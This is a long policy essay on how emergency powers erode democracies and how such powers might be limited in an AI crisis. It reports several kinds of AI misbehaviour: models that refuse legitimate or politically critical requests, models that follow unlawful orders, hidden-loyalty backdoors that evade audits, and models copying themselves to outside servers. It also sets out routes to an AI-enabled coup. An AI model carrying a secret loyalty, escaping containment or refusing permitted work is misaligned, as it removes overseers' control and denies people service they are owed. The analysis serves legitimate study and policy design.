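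In their Good Authority article, Lührmann and Rooney count 54 cases of substantial erosion across 60 countries over 43 years, a baseline risk of about 2% per country per year. A 75% increase would raise that to about 3.5%. This is serious, but most democracies under an emergency would still get through any given year without substantial erosion.

The comparison can't establish that emergencies cause the decline. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has a good reason to declare an emergency, and a coup attempt can lead to both an emergency and a crackdown. The first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever*, likewise described emergencies as a possible symptom of a sick democracy, and one that may also make it sicker.

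Natural disasters allow a better test, since a president can't cause an earthquake to gain power. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, looked at established democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that democratic decline was linked to emergencies over domestic, man-made events but not to those over natural disasters. This suggests that emergency powers do most of their damage when a political conflict gives the government a reason to use them against its opponents. But disaster emergencies may also be shorter and give governments fewer powers, which would produce the same pattern.

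In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt measured how long institutions and civil liberties took to recover after 850 emergencies around the world. A fair share of countries recovered very quickly, but recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency.

They have also used natural disasters as a test, with up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. After allowing for the number of people each disaster affected, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. Serious disasters in those countries also came with more abuses such as torture. However, the results did not depend on whether the government had declared an emergency, so it is hard to blame the use of the powers. Countries that write such constitutions may have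 other problems that make disasters deadlier.

A third study of theirs, on domestic unrest, found that civil liberties fell further when a state of emergency followed a coup. *State of Emergency* (2024) collects these studies. All this evidence fits the idea that emergencies speed up a decline that somebody wants. It gives much less reason to think that declaring an emergency will cause a government with no such intention to drift into autocracy.

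### The case against a ratchet

Many critics of emergency powers describe a ratchet, in which each crisis adds to the government's power and nothing ever reduces it. Posner and Vermeule doubted this in their 2003 paper, arguing that nobody had identified a mechanism that lets powers grow in an emergency and stops them from shrinking afterwards.

Governments have often given up emergency powers after the emergency passed. In 1918 Congress made it a crime to use abusive language about the American government in wartime, then repealed the law in 1920. The United States ended most of its wartime price controls in 1946. At the beginning of May 2020, 99 countries were under a state of emergency, and nearly all of them later lifted their lockdowns. Governments also mostly follow their own constitutions in emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed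 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, a category that includes emergencies that ran past the constitutional time limit.

Some powers lapsed only after officials had found new uses for them. Britain issued identity cards in 1939 for purposes such as rationing and conscription. By 1950, 39 government agencies were using the register, and police routinely asked motorists for their cards. One motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused to show his. In 1951 a court upheld his conviction but did not punish him, and the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for using a wartime law in this way. The government abolished the cards in February 1952.

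Posner and Vermeule predicted that later presidents would keep the powers the presidency gained after September 11, which is awkward for their view. They could reply that presidents keep those powers because the danger remains, not because of a ratchet. That may be right, but powers kept for that reason could last indefinitely when the danger has no foreseeable end.

### What separates the powers that ended

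| Measure | How long it lasted | Who felt it most | Who could keep it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency over Iran | 47 years so far | Iranians and companies that deal with them | The president |
| Egypt's emergency | Over 30 years | The government's opponents | The president and a loyal parliament |
| French emergency powers | Two years, then permanent in milder form | Terrorism suspects, many of them Muslims, and some protesters | An elected parliament |
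| British identity cards | 12 years | Everyone | Ministers |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Mostly under two years | Everyone | Governments, often with parliament's approval |
| South Korean martial law, 2024 | About six hours | Everyone, especially parliament | The president, unless parliament objected |

How long emergency powers last seems to depend more on how many people they burden than on the formal rules. Voters who can't open their shops press the government to let them, but few French voters would ever be confined to their town. Requiring parliament's approval did little to limit the powers in Egypt, where parliament was loyal to the government, or in France, where it was frightened and mostly agreed with the government.

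Opponents must also still be able to act. South Korean legislators got past soldiers into their building and voted to end martial law, and President Yoon Suk-yeol gave way. Indira Gandhi jailed her rivals under India's 1975 emergency, but she called an election in 1977 and lost. Erdoğan made sure his opponents could not do the same. Peltz similarly found that abuse was less likely where there was an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

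By this reasoning, a shutdown of a popular AI model would probably not last, because millions of users would complain. Powers to watch data centres, check the identity of cloud customers or decide who gets a new model early would be more likely to stay. The events of 2026 fit this so far. The order that took Anthropic's models away from all its customers lasted 18 days. The government's unpublished review framework, which most people have never heard of, was still in place in October.

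### A danger with no armistice

A war ends with a surrender or a treaty, and an epidemic wanes as people become immune. An AI incident can end while the danger behind it keeps growing. If someone uses a model to design a pathogen, the police can arrest him and the developer can shut the model down, but other people will still know how to build a similar model, and building one will get cheaper. If it costs $100 million today and the cost halves every year, in ten years it will cost about $100,000, which thousands of companies and some individuals could pay.

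An emergency power that lasts "until the danger has passed" would then never end, because even honest officials, asked each year, would have to say that the danger was greater than when they started. They would hardly have to argue the point, whereas the French ministers had to argue that terrorism was still a serious threat.

The danger might also shrink as defences improve. Anyone can read the code of the Morris worm, which disabled thousands of computers in 1988, but it is harmless now because people fixed the flaws it used. AI models could help defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. But nobody can say when that will happen, and it is harder to protect billions of people from a new pathogen than to patch their computers.

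The end point should therefore depend on the incident, which officials can observe, and ordinary law should deal with the lasting danger. What to observe differs between crises:

- After a loss of control, every known copy of the model is off or back inside its permitted environment, and the developer has replaced any credentials the model could read. In July 2026 this would have included the 956 secrets exposed in OpenAI's own cloud.
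- After an AI-run attack, the hospitals or power companies are working normally, and they have closed the flaw that let the attacker in.
- After a theft of weights, police have searched the thief's computers, and hosting firms have found no new copy for a set number of days.

The theft is the hardest case because nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. Quiet days are some evidence, but their value depends on the quality of the search. Suppose there is an even chance that a hidden copy exists, and that investigators would find it with probability *d* on any given day. After *n* days without finding one, the chance that it exists is

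(1 − *d*)^*n* / (1 + (1 − *d*)^*n*).

If *d* is 10%, the chance falls to about 4% after 30 days. If *d* is 1%, it is still about 43%. A government with a poor search could therefore keep its emergency powers for months by truthfully saying that it still didn't know. It would be better to set the number of quiet days in advance and end the emergency after that, even if some doubt remains. Police could keep looking for the copy with ordinary warrants, as they do for stolen explosives.

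## When the government using emergency powers also commands advanced AI

A government that keeps its emergency powers for months needs people to carry out its orders. Officials draft the orders, analysts justify them, and soldiers or police enforce them. Any of these people can refuse, resign or work slowly, and this has sometimes stopped rulers when the law had not. A ruler whose AI systems could do the same work would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

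### Soldiers and officials who refused

In March 1920 mutinous German troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, as chancellor. Officials ignored his instructions, the central bank refused to give him money, and workers across the country went on strike. He gave up after four days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners failed to take power partly because the KGB's elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon in 2025, it said that parliament had been able to end martial law quickly partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

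Refusing an order can matter even if someone else carries it out. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and lost their jobs. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the public now knew something was badly wrong, and the House began an impeachment inquiry within two weeks.

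Analysts can also refuse to pass on information that would give leaders a reason to act. In September 1983, a computer warned of incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at an early-warning centre, correctly reported the alarm as a malfunction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether humans would still be able to disobey if AI systems controlled dangerous weapons.

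This restraint often fails. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but he went to prison and other commanders obeyed. Still, a ruler who depends on people has to find some who are willing to carry out orders, and has to keep their cooperation.

AI can weaken this restraint long before it replaces everyone. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, reports that 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing video, can do work that used to take 2,000. Suppose each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing an unlawful order. At least one of 2,000 people will almost certainly refuse, but the chance that at least one of 20 will is only about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). If copies of a single model with the same 1% chance do all the work and respond identically, the chance of any refusal falls to 1%.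 In practice, officials influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and one refusal rarely stops an order, though it may expose the order. Using copies of one model could also help, because if the model did refuse, it would refuse in every office at once.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that would break the law for the person they serve, and argues that they might follow unlawful orders much more readily than government employees do. An article in Lawfare adds that AI agents have no fear of punishment, and quotes the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who called the threat of prosecuting subordinates "a very powerful check" on the executive. That threat has mattered more since the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity in 2024. If a president instructed an AI agent directly, there might be no subordinate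 for a court to punish.

### Rozenshtein's argument about the presidency

The Project Maven figure comes from a lecture in which Rozenshtein argued that AI will remove the practical limits on American presidents. In his view, their emergency powers have been limited mainly because emergencies were rare and eventually ended. AI could change this by letting hostile states attack so quickly and on such a scale that the threat never goes away.

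In Rozenshtein's scenario, a foreign adversary uses AI to attack the power grid, the financial system or water treatment. Within hours the president invokes IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and his constitutional powers. AI systems begin to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis may pass in 48 hours, but nobody dismantles the monitoring, and the next emergency adds to it. Rozenshtein thinks the constitutional system would allow this because the president would act before Congress could, the details would be secret and courts would defer. He adds that the president's own AI systems might soon determine what counts as an emergency.

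The lasting surveillance is the most believable part of the scenario, since the NSA's collection of phone records lasted well over a decade. The legal basis is weaker than Rozenshtein implies. Neither statute clearly lets a president monitor all domestic network traffic, so the president would have to rely on constitutional powers, as George W. Bush first did for the phone records. Rozenshtein also cited Trump's tariffs as an example of emergency power four months before the Supreme Court struck them down. But monitoring that people don't know about would be harder to challenge than the tariffs, because importers knew they were paying them and could sue.

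His four other mechanisms do not need an emergency:

- Enforcement. Officials now have to choose which offences to pursue. AI could find every visa overstay and start a case against each person.
- Information. A president could send every citizen personalised messages, and the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech.
- National security. Nobody can fully explain an AI system's decision, and classification hides it from Congress. In his example, a military AI system disrupts a foreign army's networks within three minutes, and the president learns about it at breakfast.
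- Control of the bureaucracy. Officials could train a model on the president's speeches and orders, then use it to check every memo against the president's preferences.

Control of the bureaucracy bears most directly on whether orders can be refused. Rozenshtein, who used to work at the Justice Department, says civil servants can delay an instruction, misinterpret it or not know what the president wants. He suggests this friction may help protect Americans from tyranny. He still wants the government to use AI, which he expects to make services faster and less biased. He admits he is more confident in his diagnosis than in his remedies.

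### How a small group could use AI to take power

Rozenshtein describes a president who mostly stays within existing legal doctrine. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, consider an outright seizure of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that AI more capable than people would let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. They describe three routes:

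- Open loyalty. A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, so he no longer needs human supporters.
- Secret loyalty. The head of an AI company or project builds a hidden allegiance into models that the army or government later adopts.
- Exclusive access. A few officials or executives have sole use of models that are far better than people at hacking, planning, persuasion or designing weapons.

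Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the paper's argument rests on the history of coups and on what AI may soon be able to do. Past coups have nearly always needed many people's cooperation. Open loyalty is the most distant route if it requires robots that can replace an army, but a government that already has a loyal army may need AI only for analysis and hacking. Experiments provide some support for the secret loyalty route. *Sleeper Agents* showed that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside tests mostly missed hidden loyalties in small models, while checks of the training data did better. Exclusive access needs the least new technology, because AI companies already have models they have not released.

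The paper recommends that AI companies forbid their models to help with coups, audit them for secret loyalties and share their capabilities with several independent groups. It recommends that governments set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the companies and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. An emergency could undo much of this at once, because it would give officials a reason to put one office in charge, keep its work secret and skip the audits.

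### Stopping a model or taking it over

Suppose a model is copying itself to outside servers, the company's chief executive refuses to stop it, and officials seize the lab. The officials can now end the danger, but they also control one of the strongest models in the world, along with an army, a police force and tax records that the chief executive never had. The government will still have this new capability after the escaped model is gone, which may take only days.

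A law can avoid most of this problem by letting officials stop a model without letting them use it.

| | Order to stop | Order to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| What the company does | Halts the model, cuts off access and keeps the weights | Hands over the weights, or runs the model as officials direct |
| What the government gains | Nothing it can use | A powerful model, perhaps without the company's safeguards |
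| Cost of a false alarm | Users lose the service for some days | The government may keep a capability it had no reason to take |
| How to reverse it | Restart the model | Return or delete the weights, though nobody can prove that no copy remains |
| Temptation to declare an emergency | Fairly small | Large |

Most acute AI crises require only an order to stop. Investigators may need to run an escaped model to understand it, but they can do that on isolated computers. If the government needs AI to defend a power company, it can buy the same service as other customers, with a priority order if necessary. Transferring a model to the government makes sense mainly when the AI company's leaders are the danger or its staff can't secure the weights.

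The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, mostly follows this distinction. It would let the homeland security secretary order "proportionate" action, "which may include" stopping a model, cutting off its users or shutting it down. The company would have to preserve the weights. The bill doesn't mention government custody or use, but "may include" leaves the list open, and a secretary could claim that ordering the company to hand over a copy was also proportionate. Congress could easily add a sentence ruling this out.

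An order to shut down an AI model can concentrate power if it exempts the government. Officials could keep running their own copy and so have exclusive access without seizing anything. In June, approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before the public did. A shutdown order should therefore cover the government's copies too, unless a court approves a specific exception. Officials could also misuse the power by switching off a model that journalists or the opposition rely on, which is a reason to require a prompt hearing even when the government gains nothing it can use.

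### The case for government control

Leaving a powerful model with its developer does not make the power accountable. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman but could not keep him out. Hall points out in *The Dictatorship Eval* that a lab head who could change a model at will would have tremendous power, which tests of the public version would not reveal. He also presents the argument that private companies should not dictate to an elected government which requests are acceptable. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Defense Secretary Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. The accusation poorly described a supplier declining a contract, but it would be reasonable if the country depended on a single company's model.

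A government can also be too weak. If a company's leaders had built a secret loyalty into their models, a law that barred officials from ever interfering with a model would protect the plotters. If several agencies all had to agree before acting, a model might escape while they argued. The risk of a coup is a reason to limit what officials do with a model, but not to leave them unable to stop it.

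AI could strengthen the other branches too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests AI might improve record-keeping and coordination and reduce corruption, depending on whether it adds to human oversight or replaces it. A congressional committee or a court could use AI to search the government's logs, as Anthropic did with its own transcripts. With that help, a judge would be less likely to defer to the executive for lack of time to read the record. But legislators and judges would need models as good as the president's, from a supplier the president can't cut off. The administration's unpublished review framework would make this harder if it lets the executive influence who gets new models first.

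### Limits on government use

The simplest limit would be for Congress to make it a crime to use a seized model for anything except inspection on isolated computers. This ban would be difficult to enforce, because secret copying is hard to detect and the prosecutors who would bring a case work for the president. The next attack would also create pressure for an exception. The ban would work better if the company or a neutral custodian kept the model's weights, because officials who wanted to break the law would first have to obtain them.

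Congress could instead split custody by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among the executive, a court and an officer of Congress, with any two of the three parts required to unlock them. American law may not allow this, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. Whoever controls the computers could also copy the weights once they were unlocked. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing control helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. A president whose party ran Congress might effectively control two parts of the key, so one should go to the opposition, much as Germany's Joint Committee reserves seats for opposition parties. The paper also warns that officials may keep signing decisions while machines determine the options, as keyholders would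 if they didn't understand a request.

Keeping logs that legislators can read would not slow the response. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would require the Defense Department to keep records of its riskiest uses of AI and name the people responsible for each. The armed services committees would normally get 15 days' notice before the first deployment of each type of use. In "extraordinary circumstances" the notice could come up to 48 hours afterwards, and an emergency would surely qualify. The committees would be told about types of use, not individual orders, and the bill would not cover the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. Logs also help only if they are kept honestly and legislators are willing to act on what they find.

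Models that refuse unlawful orders would be the closest substitute for soldiers reluctant to carry them out. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* presents such models as a way to prevent lawless government action, whereas courts usually act afterward. Current models are not reliable enough for this. In March 2026 Hall gave five leading models 138 scenarios based on the methods of authoritarian governments. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. When asked to edit code for an obviously authoritarian project, all five complied almost every time. An official could therefore get much of the work done by presenting it as routine programming.

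*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests to help the user take power from someone else. The models refused 23.6% of requests overall and 41.3% of those in which a whole society would lose power. The requests came from ordinary users and the models had their reasoning turned off, so the results can't predict how a model would respond to an official emergency order.

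AI models' refusals can also serve the people in power. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models refused 75.4% of requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed a justified exception. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that models refused 34% of requests for politically critical material about restrictive countries, compared with 14% for permissive ones. A model with these habits might decline to help citizens protest against an emergency order while helping officials enforce it.

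Even a well-trained model would often be unable to determine whether an order was lawful. Canadian courts took almost two years to find the 2022 emergency declaration unlawful, and American judges still disagree about the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. A model that refused every doubtful order could block a legitimate response in the first hours of an attack. It would be more workable to train models to refuse a short list of acts that no emergency justifies, such as stopping a legislature from meeting or helping officials defy a court. But anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to drop these refusals, so this limit too works only if the officials it is meant to restrain do not have the weights.

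## Time limits, renewal votes and sunset clauses

A time limit is a cruder restraint than a model that refuses unlawful orders, but it doesn't need anyone inside the government to object, because the power ends unless somebody acts to keep it. In an emergency, four different things can have a time limit:

- The order, such as a command to suspend one model. The Commerce Department's June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic ended only when the commerce secretary withdrew them.
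- The declaration that makes emergency powers available. The American emergency over Iran expires every November, and every president has renewed it.
- The statute that grants the power. France's 2017 counterterrorism powers had an expiry date until Parliament removed it.
- The institutions built under the power, including offices, contracts and databases. These often have no limit at all.

Limiting how long an emergency order or declaration lasts does little to prevent its reissue or to limit the use of what was built under it. A seven-day order offers no protection if the official can issue another on the eighth day, and a database built under a declaration can stay in use after the declaration ends.

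### Ackerman's escalator

The best-known proposal for limiting an emergency declaration is the "supermajoritarian escalator", which the law professor Bruce Ackerman set out in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He wanted to let the government detain suspects without the usual evidence after a terrorist attack, but only briefly. Each renewal would need a larger majority than the last.

| Stage | Approval needed | How long it lasts | Who can end it |
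|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The executive alone | One week if the legislature is sitting, otherwise two at most | Nobody has to, since it lapses |
| First vote | A majority | Two or three months | Half the legislators |
| Second vote | 60% | Two months | Just over 40% |
| Third vote | 70% | Two months | Just over 30% |
| Later votes | 80% | Two months each | Just over 20% |

In a magazine version for The American Prospect, Ackerman set the first period at two months and said he had "no stake" in the exact figures. He cares more about the rising threshold for renewal, because a simple majority can keep an emergency going. His example is Israel, where the law limits each emergency to a year but lets a bare majority renew it indefinitely. When he wrote, the country had been in an official state of emergency since its creation.

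Ackerman also thinks the escalator would change how legislators and presidents behave. Legislators could vote for the emergency right after an attack, when opposing it is hardest, and later refuse to renew it on the grounds that they had already supported it twice. A president who expected to need 70% of the vote for a later renewal would use the powers with more restraint, but would also have more reason to hide mistakes. Ackerman therefore wanted the opposition to control the committees overseeing the emergency.

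Tribe and Gudridge replied in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* that there should be no separate regime for emergencies and that ordinary constitutional law should keep operating throughout them. Ackerman had anticipated part of this objection, conceding that officials might declare emergencies over moderate crises because the procedures for doing so existed. That is a real risk, but Lazar's reply that governments without such procedures improvise applies here too.

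Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objected on moral grounds to detaining people without evidence against them, and a deadline does not answer that objection. The objection has less force against an order to suspend a model, because such an order imprisons nobody. Adrian Vermeule, a defender of executive power, argued in 2006 that the plan is self-defeating, because a public frightened enough to need it would not let its representatives adopt it or keep to it. His argument has some force at least in the United States, where a frightened Congress could repeal the 70% rule with a simple majority and the president's signature if the escalator were an ordinary statute.

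### The American rule after *Chadha*

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 limits emergency declarations to one year but lets the president renew them without a vote in Congress. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the preceding 90 days and sends it to Congress.

Congress could originally end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. That ruled out the concurrent resolution, so in 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber.

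The act also requires each chamber to "meet to consider a vote" on every emergency every six months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980, but there is no public record of Congress again discussing whether to end an emergency until 2005 or 2006. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and one had become law. That resolution ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it.

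The veto has protected emergencies that most of Congress opposed. In 2019 the House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the southern border. He vetoed the resolution the next day, and neither chamber could override him (Manne and Weinberger, *Trust the Process*, 2020). In February 2026 the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind his tariffs on Canada. The Senate had passed a similar resolution by 51 to 48 the previous April, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026) predicted another veto. Nine days after the House vote, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs.

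In that ruling, Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that a power courts read into a doubtful statute "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve", in a passage reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Lawfare replied that Congress has other tools, and Gorsuch himself mentioned its control of spending. But that control gives Congress little power over an order to an AI company, because telling a company to switch off a model costs a government almost nothing, unlike Trump's wall, which cost billions.

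### Who has to find the votes

Suppose 65% of each chamber holds the same view throughout an emergency. The outcome then depends almost entirely on the rule. The last row of the table shows the main reform bill now before Congress.

| Rule | 65% want the power to continue | 65% want it to end |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman's escalator | It ends after the second two-month period, because the next vote needs 70% | It ends within two weeks |
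| National Emergencies Act | It continues if the president renews it | It continues if the president vetoes the resolution, since 65% is less than two thirds |
| ARTICLE ONE Act | It continues, with a vote every year | It ends after 30 days |

Ackerman's rule requires supporters of emergency powers to keep winning votes, and by the end 21 of 100 senators can block renewal. The American rule requires opponents to win the votes to end the powers, and a president can defeat them with a veto backed by 34 senators. The two rules protect against different mistakes, and the American one prevents Congress from ending a necessary emergency too early, which Congress has hardly ever tried to do.

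Under the House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), Congress would no longer have to vote to end an emergency. A declaration would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it by simple majority, and each yearly renewal would need the same approval. Congress could approve some of the powers the president had claimed and reject others. If it refused approval, the president could not declare another emergency over "the same circumstances" for the rest of his term. Steve Cohen's office announced the bill's return on August 20 in *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026). An earlier version passed a House committee in September 2024 but went no further. The House of Representatives' *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025), which went to committee in June 2025, would also end every emergency after five years.

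The ARTICLE ONE Act has a large gap, because it would leave the present rules in place for emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, the sanctions law. Cohen complained in his announcement that an emergency from the Carter years is still in force, but his bill would probably not affect that emergency because it rests on IEEPA. IEEPA is also the emergency statute a president would most likely use against foreigners misusing an AI model.

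### What happened when sunsets came due

A sunset clause in the statute itself avoids the veto problem, because the power expires if Congress does nothing. The president needs Congress's agreement to keep the power, and Congress doesn't need the president's agreement to end it.

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the other two, including the power to demand business records, with little change. In May 2011 President Obama was in France, so he had a machine in Washington sign the extension shortly before the midnight deadline.

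The 2015 deadline was different, because Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013 that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records rested on the business-records power. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law did not allow bulk collection. The provisions lapsed on June 1, and the next day Congress restored them without that practice. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and Trump could not agree on terms.

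Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a similar history. Since 2008 it has let the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The government also collects messages from Americans who write to those targets. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026 the House rejected both an 18-month and a five-year extension, and Congress passed a stopgap, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026).

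Section 702 lapsed for the first time on June 12. Many members of Congress wanted a warrant requirement, but the immediate cause was a dispute over personnel. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had opposed an extension since Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies.

Little changed at first because the surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March, and the law lets such approvals run their full term, in this case until March 17, 2027. But a sunset does not restrain a president who is willing to replace the statute with an executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) also describes a letter in which two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to draft such an order, "if necessary", to fill the gap.

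Supporters of section 702 want to renew it before January, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants to act now because he expects "a very different 702" next year. Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes renewal without major reforms, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to winning those reforms (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

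Most of Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 expired on schedule after two years. Every six months, the House of Commons also voted on whether to keep the act's temporary powers. In September 2020, members had 90 minutes to debate a motion they could not amend, and approved it by 330 votes to 24. By the next vote, in March 2021, prosecutors had reviewed the charges brought under one of the act's police powers and found that all of them were wrong. The Commons still voted 484 to 76 to keep all the temporary powers. In October 2021, it renewed them without a counted vote. The votes did not cover the most important rules, the lockdowns in England, because ministers had imposed those under the 1984 public health act.

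### When expiry forces a real review

Expiry dates produced serious reviews when legislators had learned something new about how officials used the power. The Patriot Act's deadline in 2011 was as firm as the one in 2015, but in 2011 most people did not know about the bulk collection of phone records. By the 2015 deadline, Snowden's disclosures and the court's ruling had given Congress a reason to act. A law that grants emergency powers should therefore require officials to publish how they used them some months before each renewal vote.

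Renewal becomes routine when members can only accept or reject a whole package, when the vote comes hours before the deadline, or when it is attached to a bill that has to pass. Warnings of disaster add to the pressure. The Brennan Center complained in June that supporters of section 702 were saying surveillance would "go dark", although the law allowed it to continue until March. As the Pulte dispute shows, a power can also lapse for reasons that have little to do with its merits. That risk is acceptable when surveillance can continue for nine months after the lapse, but it would be less acceptable if the power were keeping a dangerous model switched off.

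### Time limits for an AI emergency

Ackerman's periods are too long for an acute AI crisis. A shorter version might look like this:

| What is limited | First limit | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|
| The order | 7 days | A judge, once, to 21 days, if independent evaluators confirm the danger |
| The declaration | 21 days | Congress, by a majority for 30 days, then by 60% for each further 30 days |
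| The statute | Two years | Congress, after a public report on every use |
| Institutions and data | 90 days after the declaration ends | Congress for an office, a court for particular records |

The 21 days leave room for a disputed vote, since Congress took 13 days to pass the bank rescue of 2008. The statute could expire in the spring of an odd-numbered year, so that a newly elected Congress would decide whether to renew it instead of one about to leave office.

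An order should also end early if the model passes a test that the government published when it issued the order, such as a check that every known copy is contained. Failing the test should never extend an order past its expiry date, because then an official could keep a model off by making the test harder. Officials could delay the test, so the order should lapse if they have not run it within a few days of the developer's request.

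A ban on reissuing an order on the same facts is hard to draft well. Hindenburg got around a similar limit on dissolving the Reichstag by giving new grounds. An official could describe an old incident as a new danger, or name a slightly updated version of the model. A better rule would require evidence that the government did not have when it issued the first order, and would let a court decide whether that evidence is new.

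The ARTICLE ONE Act is a partial model for winding down emergency measures. When an emergency ended, it would require agencies to return unspent money they had moved and cancel contracts made under the emergency. The bill does not mention data, so an AI law should also require officials to delete customer records and copies of users' conversations, except those a court orders them to keep for a particular case. Officials should keep records of their own decisions, because investigators will need them to judge whether the emergency order was justified.

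### If the model is still dangerous on the last day

A shutdown order with a fixed end date could expire while the model is still dangerous. The developer may choose to leave the model off, but one that never accepted the government's evidence probably won't. Suppose another week offline would cost users $500 million, and restarting the model while it is still dangerous would cause $100 billion in losses. Keeping it off for that week is worthwhile if the chance that it is still dangerous is above 0.5%.

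The same calculation that makes a hard expiry look reckless would also justify an extension every week for years, because an official can nearly always claim a 0.5% chance of disaster. With a deadline, the official has to show someone else the evidence for that claim.

The risk is easier to accept if the government has another way to keep a model off. Before the emergency order expires, the government should be able to ask a court for an ordinary injunction against that one model, with a full hearing, evidence the developer can contest and a right of appeal. The judge could let the developer restart the model in stages, first on isolated computers and then for a few customers. If the case is undecided on the order's last day, the judge could keep the model off for another two weeks, but only if the government had filed in time. Section 702's nine-month tail would be far too long, because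 it would remove most of the pressure to decide.

The United States has no ordinary statute that lets courts stop a dangerous model. Legislators who fear the model will therefore keep renewing the emergency, since the only alternative is to let the developer switch it back on.

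## Proposed AI emergency authorities, clause by clause

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several laws that would let the government stop a dangerous AI model, but none had passed. The proposals differ mainly in how much must go wrong before officials can act and how soon a judge can overrule them.

### The proposals

The idea predates the July incident. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill that would have licensed the most capable AI systems and given the executive branch emergency powers. Congress never took it up.

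The two most detailed emergency clauses are in U.S. House bills from July 23, 2026. As introduced, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, sponsored by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give emergency powers to the homeland security secretary. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give them to the commerce secretary. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took that bill from a 269-page draft that was only seven weeks old, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

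Trahan revised FRONTIER in November without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version leaves stronger state laws in place, unlike the July text. It is now one of three broad bills that would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The other two are the SAFE AI Act, which is a bipartisan discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3.

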